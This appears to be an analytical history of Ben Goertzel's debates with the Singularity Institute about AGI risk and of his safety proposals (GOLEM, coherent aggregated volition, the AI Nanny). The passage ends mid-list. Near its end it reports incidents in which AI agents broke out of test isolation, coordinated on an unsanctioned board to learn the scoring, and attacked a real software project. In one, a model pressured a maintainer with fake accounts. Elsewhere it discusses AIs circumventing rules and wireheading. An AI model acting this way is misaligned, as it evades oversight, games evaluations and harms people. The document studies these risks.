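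Goertzel still expected AI in general to advance quickly. In *Nine Predictions for AI in 2026, from the Father of AGI*, Goertzel (2026) pointed out in January that AI systems had the year before mastered the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for very gifted students. He expected AI to contribute to long-unsolved problems in 2026, possibly including the Millennium Prize problems, some of the hardest in mathematics. He can say without contradiction that a system may be superhuman at mathematics and still not be generally intelligent. But in 2023 he and his colleagues argued for Hyperon on the grounds that its design has the breadth a mind needs, whereas the developers of other systems can point to results like those at the Olympiad.

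In the debate with Shapira, Goertzel gave 2029 as his date for human-level AGI. This matches Kurzweil's forecast, which Goertzel had once feared would keep investors away.

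## The dispute over the "Scary Idea", 2010–2012

In October 2010, Goertzel asked on his blog for $25 million to build an "AGI toddler", and many commenters hoped he would fail. They had picked up the view, common around the Singularity Institute, that anyone who built an AGI without proving it safe would kill everybody. One told him that going ahead without being 100% sure was "committing the Holocaust". Others e-mailed to ask what he thought of the Institute's position, and on 29 October he answered with *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*.

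He wrote as a friendly critic, since he was still an adviser to the Institute and enjoyed speaking at its Singularity Summits. By his account, the relationship shrank after Tyler Emerson handed the leadership to Michael Vassar, and the Institute ended its support for OpenCog after deciding that the project was no longer within its focus.

Goertzel defined the Scary Idea as the claim that progressing towards advanced AGI without a design for "provably non-dangerous AGI", or something very similar, is highly likely to bring the human race to an involuntary end. He agreed that AGI could wipe out humanity in the worst case, as he thought nanotechnology and biotechnology could, but he objected to calling that outcome highly likely.

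### An argument nobody had written down

Goertzel had at least skimmed everything Yudkowsky had written on the subject, and he couldn't find a clear logical argument for the Scary Idea anywhere. So he put one together from what people around the Institute had told him. It had four premises:

1. A mind picked at random from all possible minds would be very unlikely to be friendly to humans.
2. Human values are complex and fragile, so an AGI with roughly human values would probably soon turn into something with little respect for them.
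3. Once AGI reaches a certain level of intelligence, a hard takeoff is fairly likely, and humans would have little hope of stopping it.
4. A hard takeoff that doesn't start from a provably Friendly design is highly likely to produce an AGI that doesn't respect humans' right to exist.

Goertzel thought the conclusion made sense if you accepted the premises, but it also depends on how likely you think they are. If you give a hard takeoff a 70% chance, and a bad outcome after one another 70%, the chance of disaster is 49%, which is too low to call "highly likely". Even chances of 20% and 50% imply a 10% risk of human extinction, and few people would board a plane with a 10% chance of crashing. In much of the dispute, one side attacked the claim that disaster was highly likely, while the other fell back on the weaker claim that the risk was too high to accept.

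### The four premises

Goertzel found the first premise "reasonably plausible". His one doubt was that a mind with enough real-world intelligence might come to feel connected to the universe and so be unwilling to crush other sentient beings, but he was no surer of this than of its opposite.

In the LessWrong discussion of Goertzel's essay, one commenter went further and said that intelligence above a certain level requires empathy, because an AI that wipes out humans gives up an endless series of profitable exchanges with them. Another used the economic idea of comparative advantage. Suppose an AI can write 10 programs or 20 reports in an hour, while a human can write a tenth of a program or one report. To write a report, the AI gives up half a program and the human gives up a tenth of one. If the AI buys reports from the human for a third of a program each, both gain, even though the AI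 is better at both tasks.

Other commenters objected that although trading with humans may be better for the AI than ignoring them, taking them apart and using the material for something more productive may be better still. The AI might also lose more by waiting for slow humans than it gains from their work. So comparative advantage protects only people whom the AI can't easily replace.

Goertzel's better objection to the first premise was that nobody plans to build a random mind. He had raised this with several people at the Institute over the years, and he set it out in a written debate with Luke Muehlhauser, the Institute's new executive director (Muehlhauser and Goertzel 2012, *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1*). He wanted to build a mind with friendly-looking goals and a roughly human way of thinking, then raise it carefully and make it part of society.

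He was right that we can learn little about this plan from the odds for a random mind. But an AGI that isn't chosen at random can still miss a small target. Suppose a good future depends on 20 separate features of human values, and the designers have a 95% chance of getting each one right. Their chance of getting all 20 right is only 36%. At 99% each, it is 82%. The force of this example depends on whether a good future really needs all 20, which is the question behind the second premise.

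Goertzel doubted that human values are fragile. He argued that they have changed throughout history and already take many forms, and he expected them to go on developing alongside AGI. But all those changes took place in people with much the same brain. Vikings and Quakers had very different values, but both felt pain, got bored and loved their children. An AI has none of these traits unless its makers manage to build them in. If they got health, safety and companionship right but forgot that people like to decide things for themselves, the AI might look after people well while making their decisions for them.

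Goertzel's wording of the premise also suggests a good copy of human values that later degrades. Muehlhauser was more worried that nobody would make a good copy in the first place, since people are confused about what they want. In 2002 Goertzel himself had predicted a gradual loss of friendly values, and he didn't explain why he now considered human values robust.

The two sides disagreed less about hard takeoff than their argument suggested. Goertzel thought one was possible, but very unlikely until somebody had built an AGI as clever as a highly intelligent human, and he expected fairly gradual progress until then. The Institute was mainly worried about what would happen afterwards, and gradual progress would help with that only if people used the time to make the system safe. By 2012 Goertzel had written an article called "Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable", and in his debate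 with Shapira he recalls expecting a human-level AGI to rewrite its own code, build itself new hardware and improve faster and faster.

On the fourth premise, Goertzel had no strong sense of how likely a takeoff was to go well if it began with an AGI that seemed friendly but had not been proved so. He thought it would depend on features of the AGI that researchers would identify by experimenting with early systems. His uncertainty counts against anyone who claims to be nearly certain of disaster, but it gives no reason to think the risk is small. Software usually has bugs in the parts that nobody has tested, and nobody can test beforehand how a system will behave once it is much cleverer than the people testing it.

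### Proof or experiment

Goertzel also doubted that anyone could build a provably safe AGI. A proof about a real machine relies on the known laws of physics, which physicists sometimes revise. Nor could a proof rule out every outside threat, such as aliens waiting to eat humanity once it reaches an IQ of 333. He suspected that any AGI running on affordable computers would have to be somewhat unpredictable. Nobody knew how to turn everyday ideas of safety or friendliness into a mathematically precise goal.

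The point about aliens is a distraction, because an engineer can prove that a bridge will carry a certain load without promising that no meteor will hit it. The last point is much more serious, since a proof that an AGI will pursue its goal is worthless if the goal is wrong. But someone at the Institute could accept all of this and conclude that nobody should build AGI, on the grounds that its makers can neither say what "safe" means nor predict what it will do.

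Goertzel proposed an ordinary scientific approach, in which researchers would build artificial toddlers, helpers for scientists, video game characters and robot butlers, and study their ethics as well as their thinking. They would use the results to develop a theory of how intelligence and ethics work in such systems. Humanity would then decide together whether to build a superhuman AI, pause, or set up an "AGI Nanny" to watch over everyone. Goertzel thought most AI researchers already took something like this for granted. He was less afraid of an early system taking off by itself than of nasty people using early AGIs as weapons or rushing to build a superhuman one.

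The decision at the end is the weakest part of the plan. Goertzel wrote in the same essay that the human race "is not going to voluntarily halt technological progress". If he was right, a pause was never a real option, whatever the results of the experiments.

He also thought that delay would kill people, because AGI could cure diseases and greatly extend life. He answered the commenter's reference to the Holocaust with his own slogan, that those who avoid building beneficial AGI are "killing my grandma". About 55 million people died in 2010, out of nearly 7 billion. Even if AGI would have prevented all of those deaths, a year's delay would save more lives than it lost if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than about 0.8 percentage points, even without counting future generations. So the grandmother argument should persuade only someone who already thinks that the risk is low or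 that waiting wouldn't reduce it.

### Hanson's comment

Goertzel named three respected thinkers who knew the Institute's views well and didn't accept the Scary Idea: Ray Kurzweil, the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom and the economist Robin Hanson. Hanson wrote in a blog post, *Goertzel on Friendly AI*, that he was "pretty skeptical" that one unnoticed machine in a basement could take over the world within a month. If it could, he thought there was only a remote chance that its makers would control it with a provably friendly design, and an even smaller chance that the design would come from a small team working in secret.

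But Hanson did expect the world economy to start growing much faster, quite suddenly, with machines doing most of the thinking. He thought uncontrolled evolution in a competitive world would inevitably produce creatures with values unlike ours, which would do things we dislike. In that sense, he thought a fast takeoff to unfriendly AI was likely. He saw little point in trying to prevent it any time soon, because that might take a world government, which he thought was riskier. He found it acceptable, if not ideal, for our descendants to have different values from ours, as we differ from our ancestors.

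Hanson's views therefore give Goertzel little support. He rejected the Institute's basement scenario and the remedy it proposed, but he was more confident than Goertzel that the future would belong to minds that don't share our values. Whether this is acceptable depends on whether those minds would leave any humans alive, which he didn't discuss in the post.

A reader of the post argued that no AI would go on making paperclips forever, because it would realise that this goal was arbitrary and that it could choose another. A second reader replied that even a pocket calculator keeps the problem separate from its method of solving it and, like Yudkowsky in 2001, thought that an AI would judge any change to its goals by the goals it already had.

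### Can a superintelligence have a stupid goal?

Muehlhauser and Goertzel discussed this question between January and May 2012. They agreed that AGI would probably arrive that century, that it would transform the world and that it might destroy humanity.

Goertzel's definition of intelligence, the ability to achieve complex goals in complex environments, allows any goal that is complex enough. A machine could therefore be extremely intelligent and have the sole goal of turning every molecule in the universe into an image of Mickey Mouse. Goertzel accepted this, but he felt that the goal was stupid and "out of harmony with the Cosmos". Muehlhauser didn't know what that phrase meant. He agreed that the goal was stupid by human standards, but thought the machine would have no reason to follow them. He also thought it would keep its goal, for the reasons Omohundro had given in 2008.

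Pressed to explain, Goertzel gave what he called a "first rough stab". He thought that if a highly intelligent system interacted freely with the world and could change its top goals in the light of experience, it would be very unlikely to end up with the goal of filling the universe with Mickey Mouses. Working everything out from explicit goals takes a lot of computing, he reasoned, so a real mind would partly run on processes that serve no explicit goal, and these could move it away from some goals and towards others. He admitted that he had no rigorous argument for this, and said the Institute had none for the opposite view.

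Goertzel may well have been right about the Mickey Mouses, but a goal can be sensible by cosmic standards and still be fatal to humans. A mind that drifted into exploring all of mathematics would have a rich and interesting goal, and it might try to use the Earth's energy to pursue it. To reassure anyone, Goertzel needed to show that minds drift towards goals that include people.

In the second part of their debate (Muehlhauser and Goertzel 2012, *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 2*), Muehlhauser and Goertzel discussed a paper by Bostrom. His Orthogonality Thesis holds that in principle a mind of almost any intelligence could have almost any final goal. Goertzel replied, "who cares about possibility 'in principle'?" He proposed an Interdependency Thesis, which holds that in the actual world different levels of intelligence go with different kinds of goals. Bostrom had imagined a superintelligence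 that values only calculating the decimals of pi. Goertzel thought such a simple task didn't need superintelligence, so a system built for it would probably end up with some less idiotic goal.

Pi was a poor example because, as one reader pointed out, people already spend their lives on it, proving theorems, inventing faster methods and building special supercomputers. Another reader thought the Institute's supporters should stop citing the Orthogonality Thesis altogether, because defending it made it look as if the burden of proof was theirs. In this reader's view, nobody knew which goals go with very great power, so anyone who thought such power makes a mind kinder should have to argue for it.

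Bostrom's other thesis was that some intermediate goals would help an agent achieve a "wide range" of final goals, so many intelligent agents would probably pursue them. Gathering energy and computing power are obvious candidates. Goertzel found "wide range" weaselly. If gathering energy were worthwhile for 60 out of every 100 possible goals, that would be a wide range, but careful engineers could give an agent one of the other 40. He thought Bostrom's conclusion followed only if something like natural selection was picking the agents.

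Muehlhauser answered that an intelligent system needs no selection to make it gather energy, because it will do so whenever that helps its plans. If programmers added a rule against this, he argued, a superhuman AGI would look for a way around it. He seems to have the stronger argument for most ambitious goals, since it is hard to think of a large project that more energy wouldn't help. Goertzel's remaining hope was that engineers would choose the goals themselves carefully, so a great deal depends on how well they can do that.

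Muehlhauser also suggested replacing the word "intelligence" with "optimization power", the ability to make the world fit one's preferences. He argued that a machine with enormous optimization power, whose final goal was to solve the Riemann hypothesis (a famous mathematical problem), would do so by whatever means necessary. Goertzel thought this was like a dog describing a human as an "eating and mating power", which is accurate but misses most of what humans do. The comparison is worrying for an optimist, though, because dogs have no say in whether people keep them as pets or put them down.

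### What each side would accept as an argument

Muehlhauser had suspected from the start that he and Goertzel disagreed about how to reason. He relied on logic, probability theory, decision theory and what psychologists know about human error. Goertzel used probability theory in his own software but didn't think it was the one correct way to reason. He pointed out that the physicist Richard Cox's mathematical argument for it assumes that a mind reaches the same estimate by every route to a conclusion. A mind with limited computing power can't ensure this. Muehlhauser said that such minds should approximate the ideal as well as they can. Goertzel replied that no theorem shows this is the best use of limited computing power.

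Goertzel also suspected that precognition and extrasensory perception are real, and that people might be unable to understand them fully through science in its present form. This lost him support. One LessWrong reader wrote that the exchange "significantly decreased my probability" that he was a careful thinker about AI. Another, more sympathetic reader thought that people on LessWrong imagined a computer program with an explicit goal, while Goertzel imagined something partly like a person.

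Goertzel, for his part, wanted a rigorous argument for the Scary Idea. In 2010 Anna Salamon of the Institute gave a guest lecture in a course that he and his father taught at Rutgers University. As he remembered it, she told the students that a superhuman AGI without an explicit theory of Friendliness was almost sure to destroy humanity. When he asked why, she said that a random mind was unlikely to be friendly to humans. He objected that nobody would build a mind at random, and she replied that there was still some risk, so it was better to be safe than sorry. He had similar conversations with Yudkowsky, Vassar, Emerson and others. Michael Anissimov, who had long worked for the Institute, had promised to write out a systematic argument but hadn't done it.

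Goertzel asked the Institute to do one of three things in public: give up the Scary Idea, present a rigorous argument for it, or admit that it was an intuition. He would have been happy with a non-mathematical argument like the philosopher David Chalmers's careful paper on the Singularity. He said he would stop his work if anyone gave him a rational argument that it would probably destroy humanity.

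Muehlhauser agreed with the complaint, saying publicly that the Scary Idea was a common view at the Institute and that nobody had published a clear, formal argument for it, at least not to his satisfaction. He planned to write up whatever he still believed after working through the arguments. He and Salamon had just written an introductory paper arguing that an uncontrolled intelligence explosion *could* destroy everything we value. Goertzel found this claim almost obvious, and far milder than what he kept hearing in conversation.

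Some readers didn't see what was missing from the argument. One set it out clearly in four steps: a hard takeoff makes an AI extremely powerful; its goals become permanently fixed; unless those goals include every important human value, the results are horrible; and an AI won't arrive at human values by itself. This reader considered only the first step speculative. Another replied that the second was questionable too and that nobody had supported the third or fourth with strong technical arguments.

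At the end of the debate, Goertzel said that on both sides "the strings of reason are pulled by the puppet-master of intuition". The Institute's people felt that AGI would almost certainly kill everyone, while he felt strongly that OpenCog could become a benevolent, human-level mind if people raised it well. Each side could argue only that the outcome it had in mind was plausible.

Goertzel thought this was enough for him to continue. He argued that people in a modern democracy may start a project on a hunch, but need a very strong argument, or a lot of hysteria, to ban someone else's. This is a fair description of politics in 2012, but whether it justifies continuing depends on who bears the risk. A person who opens a restaurant on a hunch mostly risks his own savings, while Goertzel admitted that the worst case for AGI was the death of everyone.

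### Whose intuitions are more reliable?

If neither side has strong arguments, outsiders can still judge how much weight to give each side's intuitions. *Strong intutions. Weak arguments. What to do?*, a LessWrong post about the end of the debate, suggests looking at how people came by their intuitions, how many others share them and how accurate their earlier ones were.

One commenter argued that Goertzel did badly on this test, because in 2001 he had believed that Webmind was close to a thinking machine. Eleven years later, human-level AI still seemed far away.

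A critic of the Institute replied that its people had even less basis for their views. Goertzel's intuitions came from years of building software, while theirs came from idealised models that might have little to do with any program that could run on a real computer. If the mistake about Webmind showed that Goertzel didn't understand AI well enough, the critic argued, people with less technical experience must understand it even less. The critic added that Goertzel at least admitted he was relying on intuition, and that if he was badly wrong about OpenCog, it wouldn't work.

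Goertzel had two separate intuitions: that OpenCog would become intelligent and that it would turn out kind. If he was wrong about the first, the project would waste money, and the second would matter only if he was right about the first. His 2001 mistake is direct evidence about the first intuition. It bears on the second only because it suggests that he was generally overconfident in his own designs. That is still relevant, since no AGI existed on which he could have tested his views about kindness.

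The Institute had no record of successful forecasts to set against Goertzel's either. Yudkowsky didn't see the danger of his own 1997 designs until years later. His change of mind could be a sign that he learns from his errors, or a reason to distrust his current certainty too. Another commenter noted that mathematicians also depend on intuition, but train it for years on problems with known answers. In 2012 nobody had trained their intuition about superintelligence this way.

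### Goertzel's later views

Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* brought these worries to a much larger audience. *Superintelligence: Fears, Promises and Potentials* (Goertzel, 2015), a long review, disputed Bostrom's view that governments should regulate advanced AI heavily and perhaps restrict it to a small group of approved researchers. It also compared Bostrom and Yudkowsky with David Weinbaum and Viktoras Veitas, who had proposed "open-ended intelligence". This idea, which Goertzel has since adopted, treats minds as living, self-organising systems that try both to survive and to outgrow themselves, and that change together with their surroundings. It is a more developed version of what he had tried to tell Muehlhauser about the Cosmos.

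Goertzel was still wary of safety proofs in May 2024, when he called provably safe AGI "potentially a very dangerous concept" in response to a paper by researchers who wanted AI with guaranteed safety.

In 2025 Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In a blog post named after the book, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who read a draft, sums up Yudkowsky's long-standing warning that an AI might soon surpass humans and kill everyone in pursuit of whatever strange goal it ended up with. Fifteen years after Goertzel's essay, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, still complained that critics of their work offered no standard argument or single text for them to answer, though they thought the new book came closest.

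Goertzel replied to the book that October in *Why "Everyone Dies" Gets AGI All Wrong*, and said his conclusion was largely the same as in 2010. He again accepted that nobody can be certain AGI won't cause human extinction, and again objected to concluding from this that "everyone dies". He argued that people will create "mind children" that start with some version of human values and the purpose of serving at least some humans. He added that AGI would be safer if thousands or millions of people helped to develop and govern it, because no single group's narrow goals would then dominate. He worried more about the years before superintelligence, when machines might take jobs faster than poor countries could support the unemployed, leading to terrorism and fascist crackdowns. He also feared that talk of doom would leave AGI to a small elite or to the least scrupulous developers.

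Part of his new evidence was that mammals tend to be both more intelligent and more compassionate than reptiles, and that humans extend their compassion further than most mammals do. The rest was that trainers can shape the behaviour of language models, which he took as a hint that machines can learn values. But mammals evolved to care for their young, and an AI has no such history. The point about training even supports the thesis he was attacking, because if trainers can push the same model towards kindness or away from it, its intelligence doesn't determine its values.

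Goertzel also accused Yudkowsky and Soares of treating beneficial AGI as impossible. A reader pointed out that their claim covered only superintelligence built with anything like current techniques. Goertzel doesn't think those techniques will produce AGI at all, so they may have disagreed less on this point than he supposed.

He went a little further in his debate with Shapira, agreeing that a superintelligence could kill everyone, and that an AI less intelligent than humans could too if somebody connected buggy code to the most powerful weapons. He called the Orthogonality Thesis "very dishonest and misleading". Yet he said he had tried to convince himself that a superintelligence would probably become compassionate even if it started out nasty, and hadn't "quite managed to yet". If intelligence doesn't reliably make a mind kind, much depends on how it starts out, as Yudkowsky had been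 saying since 2001.

Researchers now have real systems to study, and experiment has become their main method, as Goertzel wanted. The results don't fully fit either side's view. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. The independent evaluator METR reported in August 2026 that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 had joined the attack, apparently mainly to learn how the test was scored. In another test that month, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to put pressure on its maintainer. The UK AI Security Institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) reported that telling the model its target was a real person didn't make it attack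 less often in replays, although it often said such attacks were harmful when researchers asked it separately. These systems weren't random minds, since their makers had trained them on human writing and wanted them to behave, but the makers still failed to get the behavior they wanted, much as the Singularity Institute had feared. Neither case was a hard takeoff, however, and researchers learned what had gone wrong by studying actual systems, as Goertzel had said they would. Newer Claude models attacked less often in the same scenario, but they also said more often that they were being tested, so it is hard to know how much of the improvement would carry over to situations they believed were real.

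## Goertzel's proposals for building safer AGI, 2002–2012

While Goertzel argued with the Singularity Institute about how dangerous AGI would be, he also proposed ways to make it safer. In a 2010 blog post, *Coherent Aggregated Volition*, he divided the task into three problems: building an AGI that pursues its goals rationally, preserving the spirit of those goals as the AGI rewrites itself, and choosing goals that are good for people. He thought OpenCog's design had a high chance of solving the first problem, and he considered goal stability the main open question.

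### An AGI that only answers questions

The simplest way to limit an AGI like Novamente is to make it an oracle, which only answers questions. It might read thousands of biology papers and suggest a gene to study, but biologists would decide whether to run the experiment. If the oracle had bad goals, it would have no robots or bank accounts to use in pursuing them.

The oracle could still do harm through the people who use its answers. A reader of another of Goertzel's posts, *Creating Predictably Beneficial AGI* (2010), pointed out that even a passive system gives its users new powers, and that some users are very suggestible. The oracle would therefore have to know something about people before deciding what to tell them. A biologist might also ask for a drug and get a recipe that nobody in the laboratory fully understands. If the laboratory makes the drug anyway, the oracle has indirectly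 affected the world.

An oracle is a mild form of "AI boxing", which means confining an AGI to a controlled environment with little outside contact. Goertzel later favoured almost the opposite. In *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, he and Pitt (2012) wanted a self-improving AGI to interact constantly with people, because they thought it was more likely to go wrong in isolation.

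### The mathematics of goal drift

In 2002 Goertzel predicted that small errors would gradually change an AI's friendly goals. *On the Preservation of Goals in Self-Modifying AI Systems* (Goertzel, 2008) returns to the problem using hypersets, which are sets that can contain themselves. They suit goals that refer to themselves, such as "help people, and preserve this whole goal, including this clause". The paper treats each self-modification as a function that takes in the current goals and returns slightly different ones. A long series of modifications is then a long series of functions with some randomness, which mathematicians already had a theory for.

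As a simplified example, suppose one could measure how far an AI's goals are from the original ones, and that each rewrite adds an error of 1. If the AI also corrects half of the existing distance each time, the distance never reaches 2. If each rewrite instead increases the existing distance by 10%, the distance passes 1,000 after 49 rewrites.

The stable case is reassuring only if the AI corrects itself towards the original goals. If something pulls it towards indifference instead, as Goertzel predicted in 2001, it will settle there just as reliably.

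Goertzel concluded only that important human-friendly goals "might plausibly" survive, and he left open how serious goal drift would be. He warned readers not to think he had proved anything just because he used equations.

A few days earlier, he had described one way goals can change, "subgoal alienation", in which a subgoal outlives the goal it was supposed to serve. For example, a man who dislikes children may love playing with his puppy, although the desire to play with the young evolved because it helped people raise their own. Similarly, an AGI might start collecting data to help people and keep collecting it after it has stopped caring about them. Goertzel thought designers might want to minimise this. But he also valued play because it can give a mind new goals, so he didn't want goals to be completely fixed.

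In 2010 Goertzel suggested giving an AGI, besides its main goal, the aim of keeping it simple to estimate how well it will achieve that goal. He called this the Simple Optimization Machine, or SOMA, and meant it to stop an AGI's behaviour from becoming impossible to predict. One version would require the estimate to be simple enough for a well-educated human to understand.

SOMA could fail because the AGI may simplify the world as well as itself. People are hard to predict, and the world would be much simpler if everybody followed the same timetable. The designers would have to rule this out in the main goal or its constraints, so they would still need to know exactly what they wanted.

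### GOLEM and the "Chinese parent"

In March 2010 Goertzel discussed these problems with a Chinese friend. She said that a self-modifying AGI needs a traditional Chinese parent, who watches it from the outside and keeps nagging it about its original goals. Goertzel laughed, then realised that the design he was working on already had one. In *Chinese Parent Theorem* (2010), he described how this design would choose a new version of its own program:

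1. A Searcher looks for candidate programs.
2. A Predictor estimates which futures each candidate would lead to.
3. A Goal Evaluator, which is the "parent" and isn't part of the AGI, scores those futures by how well they fulfil the goal.
4. A fixed Metaprogram installs the candidate with the best expected score.

Suppose the current program has an expected score of 60. Candidate A has a 70% chance of leading to a future that scores 90 and a 30% chance of one that scores 10, so its expected score is 66. Candidate B has a 95% chance of a future that scores 80 and a 5% chance of one that scores 20, which gives 77, so the Metaprogram installs B. The Metaprogram can also replace the Searcher and the Predictor, but a hard-wired Tester first checks how well each new Predictor would have predicted the past.

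This improves on Novamente's MaximizeFriendliness node, whose meaning could shift along with the rest of the network. If a candidate program has a strange new concept of a person, the Evaluator still scores the program's future using the old concept.

The design appears to be an early version of GOLEM (Goal-Oriented LEarning Meta-Architecture), which shares several of its parts and which Goertzel published in a journal in 2014. GOLEM is a framework that engineers could put around many kinds of AGI. *The General Theory of General Intelligence* (2021) explains that OpenCog could supply the first version of its learning components.

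Goertzel called an AGI "steadfast" if it keeps pursuing the same goals over a long time. He thought he could prove that his design was steadfast if the Evaluator worked correctly and nobody tampered with the hardware, but he got only partway through the proof before other work distracted him. One reader, Tim Tyler, wanted a proof that the system wouldn't "wirehead" itself by tampering with its own score instead of achieving its goal. Goertzel replied that it could do this only by changing the Evaluator or the fixed parts, and that a proof of steadfastness would rule out such changes. His answer is reasonable, since the goal would include preserving those parts, but the proof would assume the hardware was safe, and a superhuman AGI might alter it by accident or through a mistaken prediction.

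The Evaluator itself is a bigger weakness, and a better Searcher makes the problem worse. Suppose the Evaluator badly overrates one future in 10,000. A person comparing ten plans would probably never encounter one, but a program that searches through a million would find about a hundred of these futures and rank them at the top of its list.

Goertzel also thought the Evaluator was the hard part. It would have to update the goal as the world changed while preserving the goal's spirit, which he considered very subjective. If another GOLEM acted as the Evaluator, it would need a parent of its own, a "Chinese Grandparent". The series would have to end somewhere, perhaps with a human, some fixed code or a summary of what humanity wants.

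### Coherent aggregated volition

Yudkowsky had already proposed a way to find out what humanity wants, because he thought any simple goal would be disastrous. In one of his examples, an AI trained to make humans smile covers the solar system with tiny smiley faces. He called his proposal coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) and described it as "our wish if we knew more, thought faster" and were more like the people we want to be. The AI would work out this wish and act on it where people's wishes agree.

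In Yudkowsky's main example, Fred has decided to kill Steve. Fred says that Steve hurts people, but his real motive is hatred. Fred believes that hatred never justifies killing, and if he became the person he hopes to be, he would be horrified by his plan. Yudkowsky therefore didn't count the murder as part of Fred's volition.

In Goertzel's version of the story, Fred wants to marry Susie because, without knowing it, he is attracted to her resemblance to his mother. A wiser Fred would be disgusted by this, so by the same reasoning Fred doesn't really want to marry her. Goertzel said he would be "extremely wary" of any being that decided such things for him. He thought finding them out for yourself was part of being human. He also pointed out that Fred could develop in many different ways, so the result would depend on how the AI averaged all the possible future Freds.

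Goertzel's own proposal, coherent aggregated volition (CAV), starts from what people want and believe now. He grouped a person's goals and beliefs into what he called a "gobs", because most goals make sense only given certain beliefs. A computer would search for a single gobs that is logically consistent, compact, well supported by evidence and as similar as possible, on average, to everyone's own.

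For example, imagine ten villagers who are deciding whether to build a dam:

| Villagers | Protect the forest? | Build the dam? | Would the dam flood the forest? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | Yes | Yes | No |
| 3 | Yes | No | Yes |
| 3 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes (7–3) | Yes (7–3) | Yes (6–4) |

Every villager's view is consistent, but separate majorities want to protect a forest, want to build a dam, and believe the dam would flood the forest. CAV rejects this combination and looks for the nearest consistent one. The view of the four villagers agrees with 18 of the 30 answers, while the other two views agree with 16 each. If only similarity mattered, CAV would choose the four villagers' view, which is to protect the forest and build the dam on the assumption that the dam is harmless. If surveyors then found that the dam would flood the forest, the evidence would count against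 that view. The other two would be tied, and a technical setting such as how the program measures compactness might decide whether the village builds the dam.

Goertzel listed six choices of this kind that programmers would have to make. He considered this a "feature not a bug" and suspected that CEV would have just as many if anyone defined it as precisely. He was probably right about CEV, but the choices are still important. One reader, Ed Porter, asked how CAV would handle a wish that matters enormously to a minority, such as that of three families not to lose their homes to the dam. Goertzel left the question for a more detailed version.

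In experiments, when PLN repaired an inconsistent set of beliefs by changing one belief at a time, it sometimes ended up very far from where it had started, even though a consistent set was nearby. Goertzel took this small piece of evidence as a warning against CEV's gradual extrapolation, though he gave no figures and admitted that the two processes aren't quite the same.

CAV's main danger is that it would preserve people's faults, and Goertzel accepted that it would probably inherit more of the "bad" side of humanity than CEV would. Goertzel and Pitt gave the example of Bob, who often has a strong desire to kill all Martians but hopes to become a non-violent person. CEV would ignore the desire because of Bob's hopes, whereas CAV would ignore it because hardly anyone shares it. If most people hated Martians, CAV might keep the hatred. Harmful views can be that widespread, since most people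 in many past societies accepted slavery. CEV would handle popular hatreds better if somebody could work out what people would want after outgrowing them, but nobody knew how.

Goertzel thought people could try CAV on simple software agents straight away, but a version for all of humanity might need brain scanners that didn't exist yet. Tyler asked what would happen if AGI came first. Goertzel suggested that an AGI that generally wanted to please people could invent the scanners itself. Tyler replied that this assumed a solution to the problem they were trying to solve.

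### The AI Nanny

Goertzel also worried that people would misuse other technologies before anyone knew how to build a reliably friendly superintelligence. In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011), he proposed a more limited system to gain time. It would be about as far above humans in intelligence as humans are above apes, with access to surveillance systems around the world and control of a huge number of robots. It would prevent the development of any technology that threatened its work, and help to end disease, involuntary death and scarcity. It would avoid actions that a strong majority of humans would oppose if they knew about them beforehand.

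The Nanny would strongly resist changing its goals or rapidly increasing its own intelligence. It would listen to thoughtful people who said it had misunderstood its goals, and it would have to hand over control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years.

Goertzel argued that nobody could stop technology from advancing, and that small groups would be able to do more and more damage with less money and skill. He asked readers to imagine a few hundred brilliant, disaffected young scientists joining forces with terrorists. He thought human governments would find it increasingly hard to keep watch. He didn't want to halt technology for good. He thought an AI Nanny would be much easier to build than a machine that could reliably bring about a good Singularity.

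Goertzel called the idea of an AI Nanny "odious" and said that part of him rebelled against it, but compared it to government, which he also disliked but thought necessary. Somebody would have to install the Nanny without asking everyone's permission, or the great powers would have to cooperate far more closely than they did. He thought an open, international project would make the builders less likely to secretly program the Nanny to obey only them. He answered only "Oops" to the question of what would happen if someone discovered a fatal flaw just after the Nanny took over.

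In *LINK*, posted on LessWrong, Althaus (2011) asked whether such a Nanny would be almost as hard to build as a Friendly AI. Vladimir Nesov thought it would be even harder, because its builders would face the usual problems and also have to make it carry out one specific wish. He feared that people would call ordinary AGI projects Nannies without changing them.

A reader called jimrandomh liked the idea of limiting an AI's intelligence for a while, but only as a stage in testing, and thought the Nanny's goals could drift even if it never modified itself, because the world and the meanings of its concepts would change. The rule about majorities could also fail, because the Nanny could divide an objectionable plan into innocent-looking pieces, or people might come to trust it so much that they never objected. Making an AI open to good corrections also leaves it open to bad ones. Another commenter,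 Richard Kennaway, doubted that the Nanny would ever give up power, pointing out that Britain introduced its income tax as a temporary measure in 1842 and has renewed it every year since.

In his essay, Goertzel rejects the objection about difficulty, which he had heard from a critic he didn't name, as "wholly implausible". He wrote that keeping an AI's goals intact through radical self-improvement raised deep philosophical and technical problems, and that nobody could be sure what something vastly more intelligent than its makers would do. He considered building a Nanny, by contrast, "merely" a very difficult, very large engineering project.

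This answers only half of the objection. A Nanny that hardly modifies itself avoids one of the hardest parts of Friendly AI, but its builders still have to specify exactly what they want, and get it right before giving it control of the world. If they make a mistake, the Nanny's resistance to changing its goals may preserve the mistake for 200 years. Goertzel admitted that he had no perfect solution to this. The Nanny was supposed to be open to correction, but it might misinterpret that instruction too. In an academic version of the proposal, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*, he also considered a Nanny that would hold back the Singularity forever.

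### Nine ways to improve the odds

Goertzel and Pitt didn't believe anyone could guarantee that an AGI would be friendly, so they looked for ways to make it "significantly more likely than not". They recommended that developers:

1. give an AGI the ability to acquire ethical knowledge of every kind, from rules to empathy and habits;
2. teach it ethics through rich interaction, at a level that suits its stage of development;
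3. give it a stable hierarchy of goals;
4. make sure that early self-improvement is fairly slow and involves many people;
5. connect it closely to the "global brain" of people, computers and the Internet;
6. help people with very different views to reach a deep consensus;
7. create a community of AGIs that support one another;
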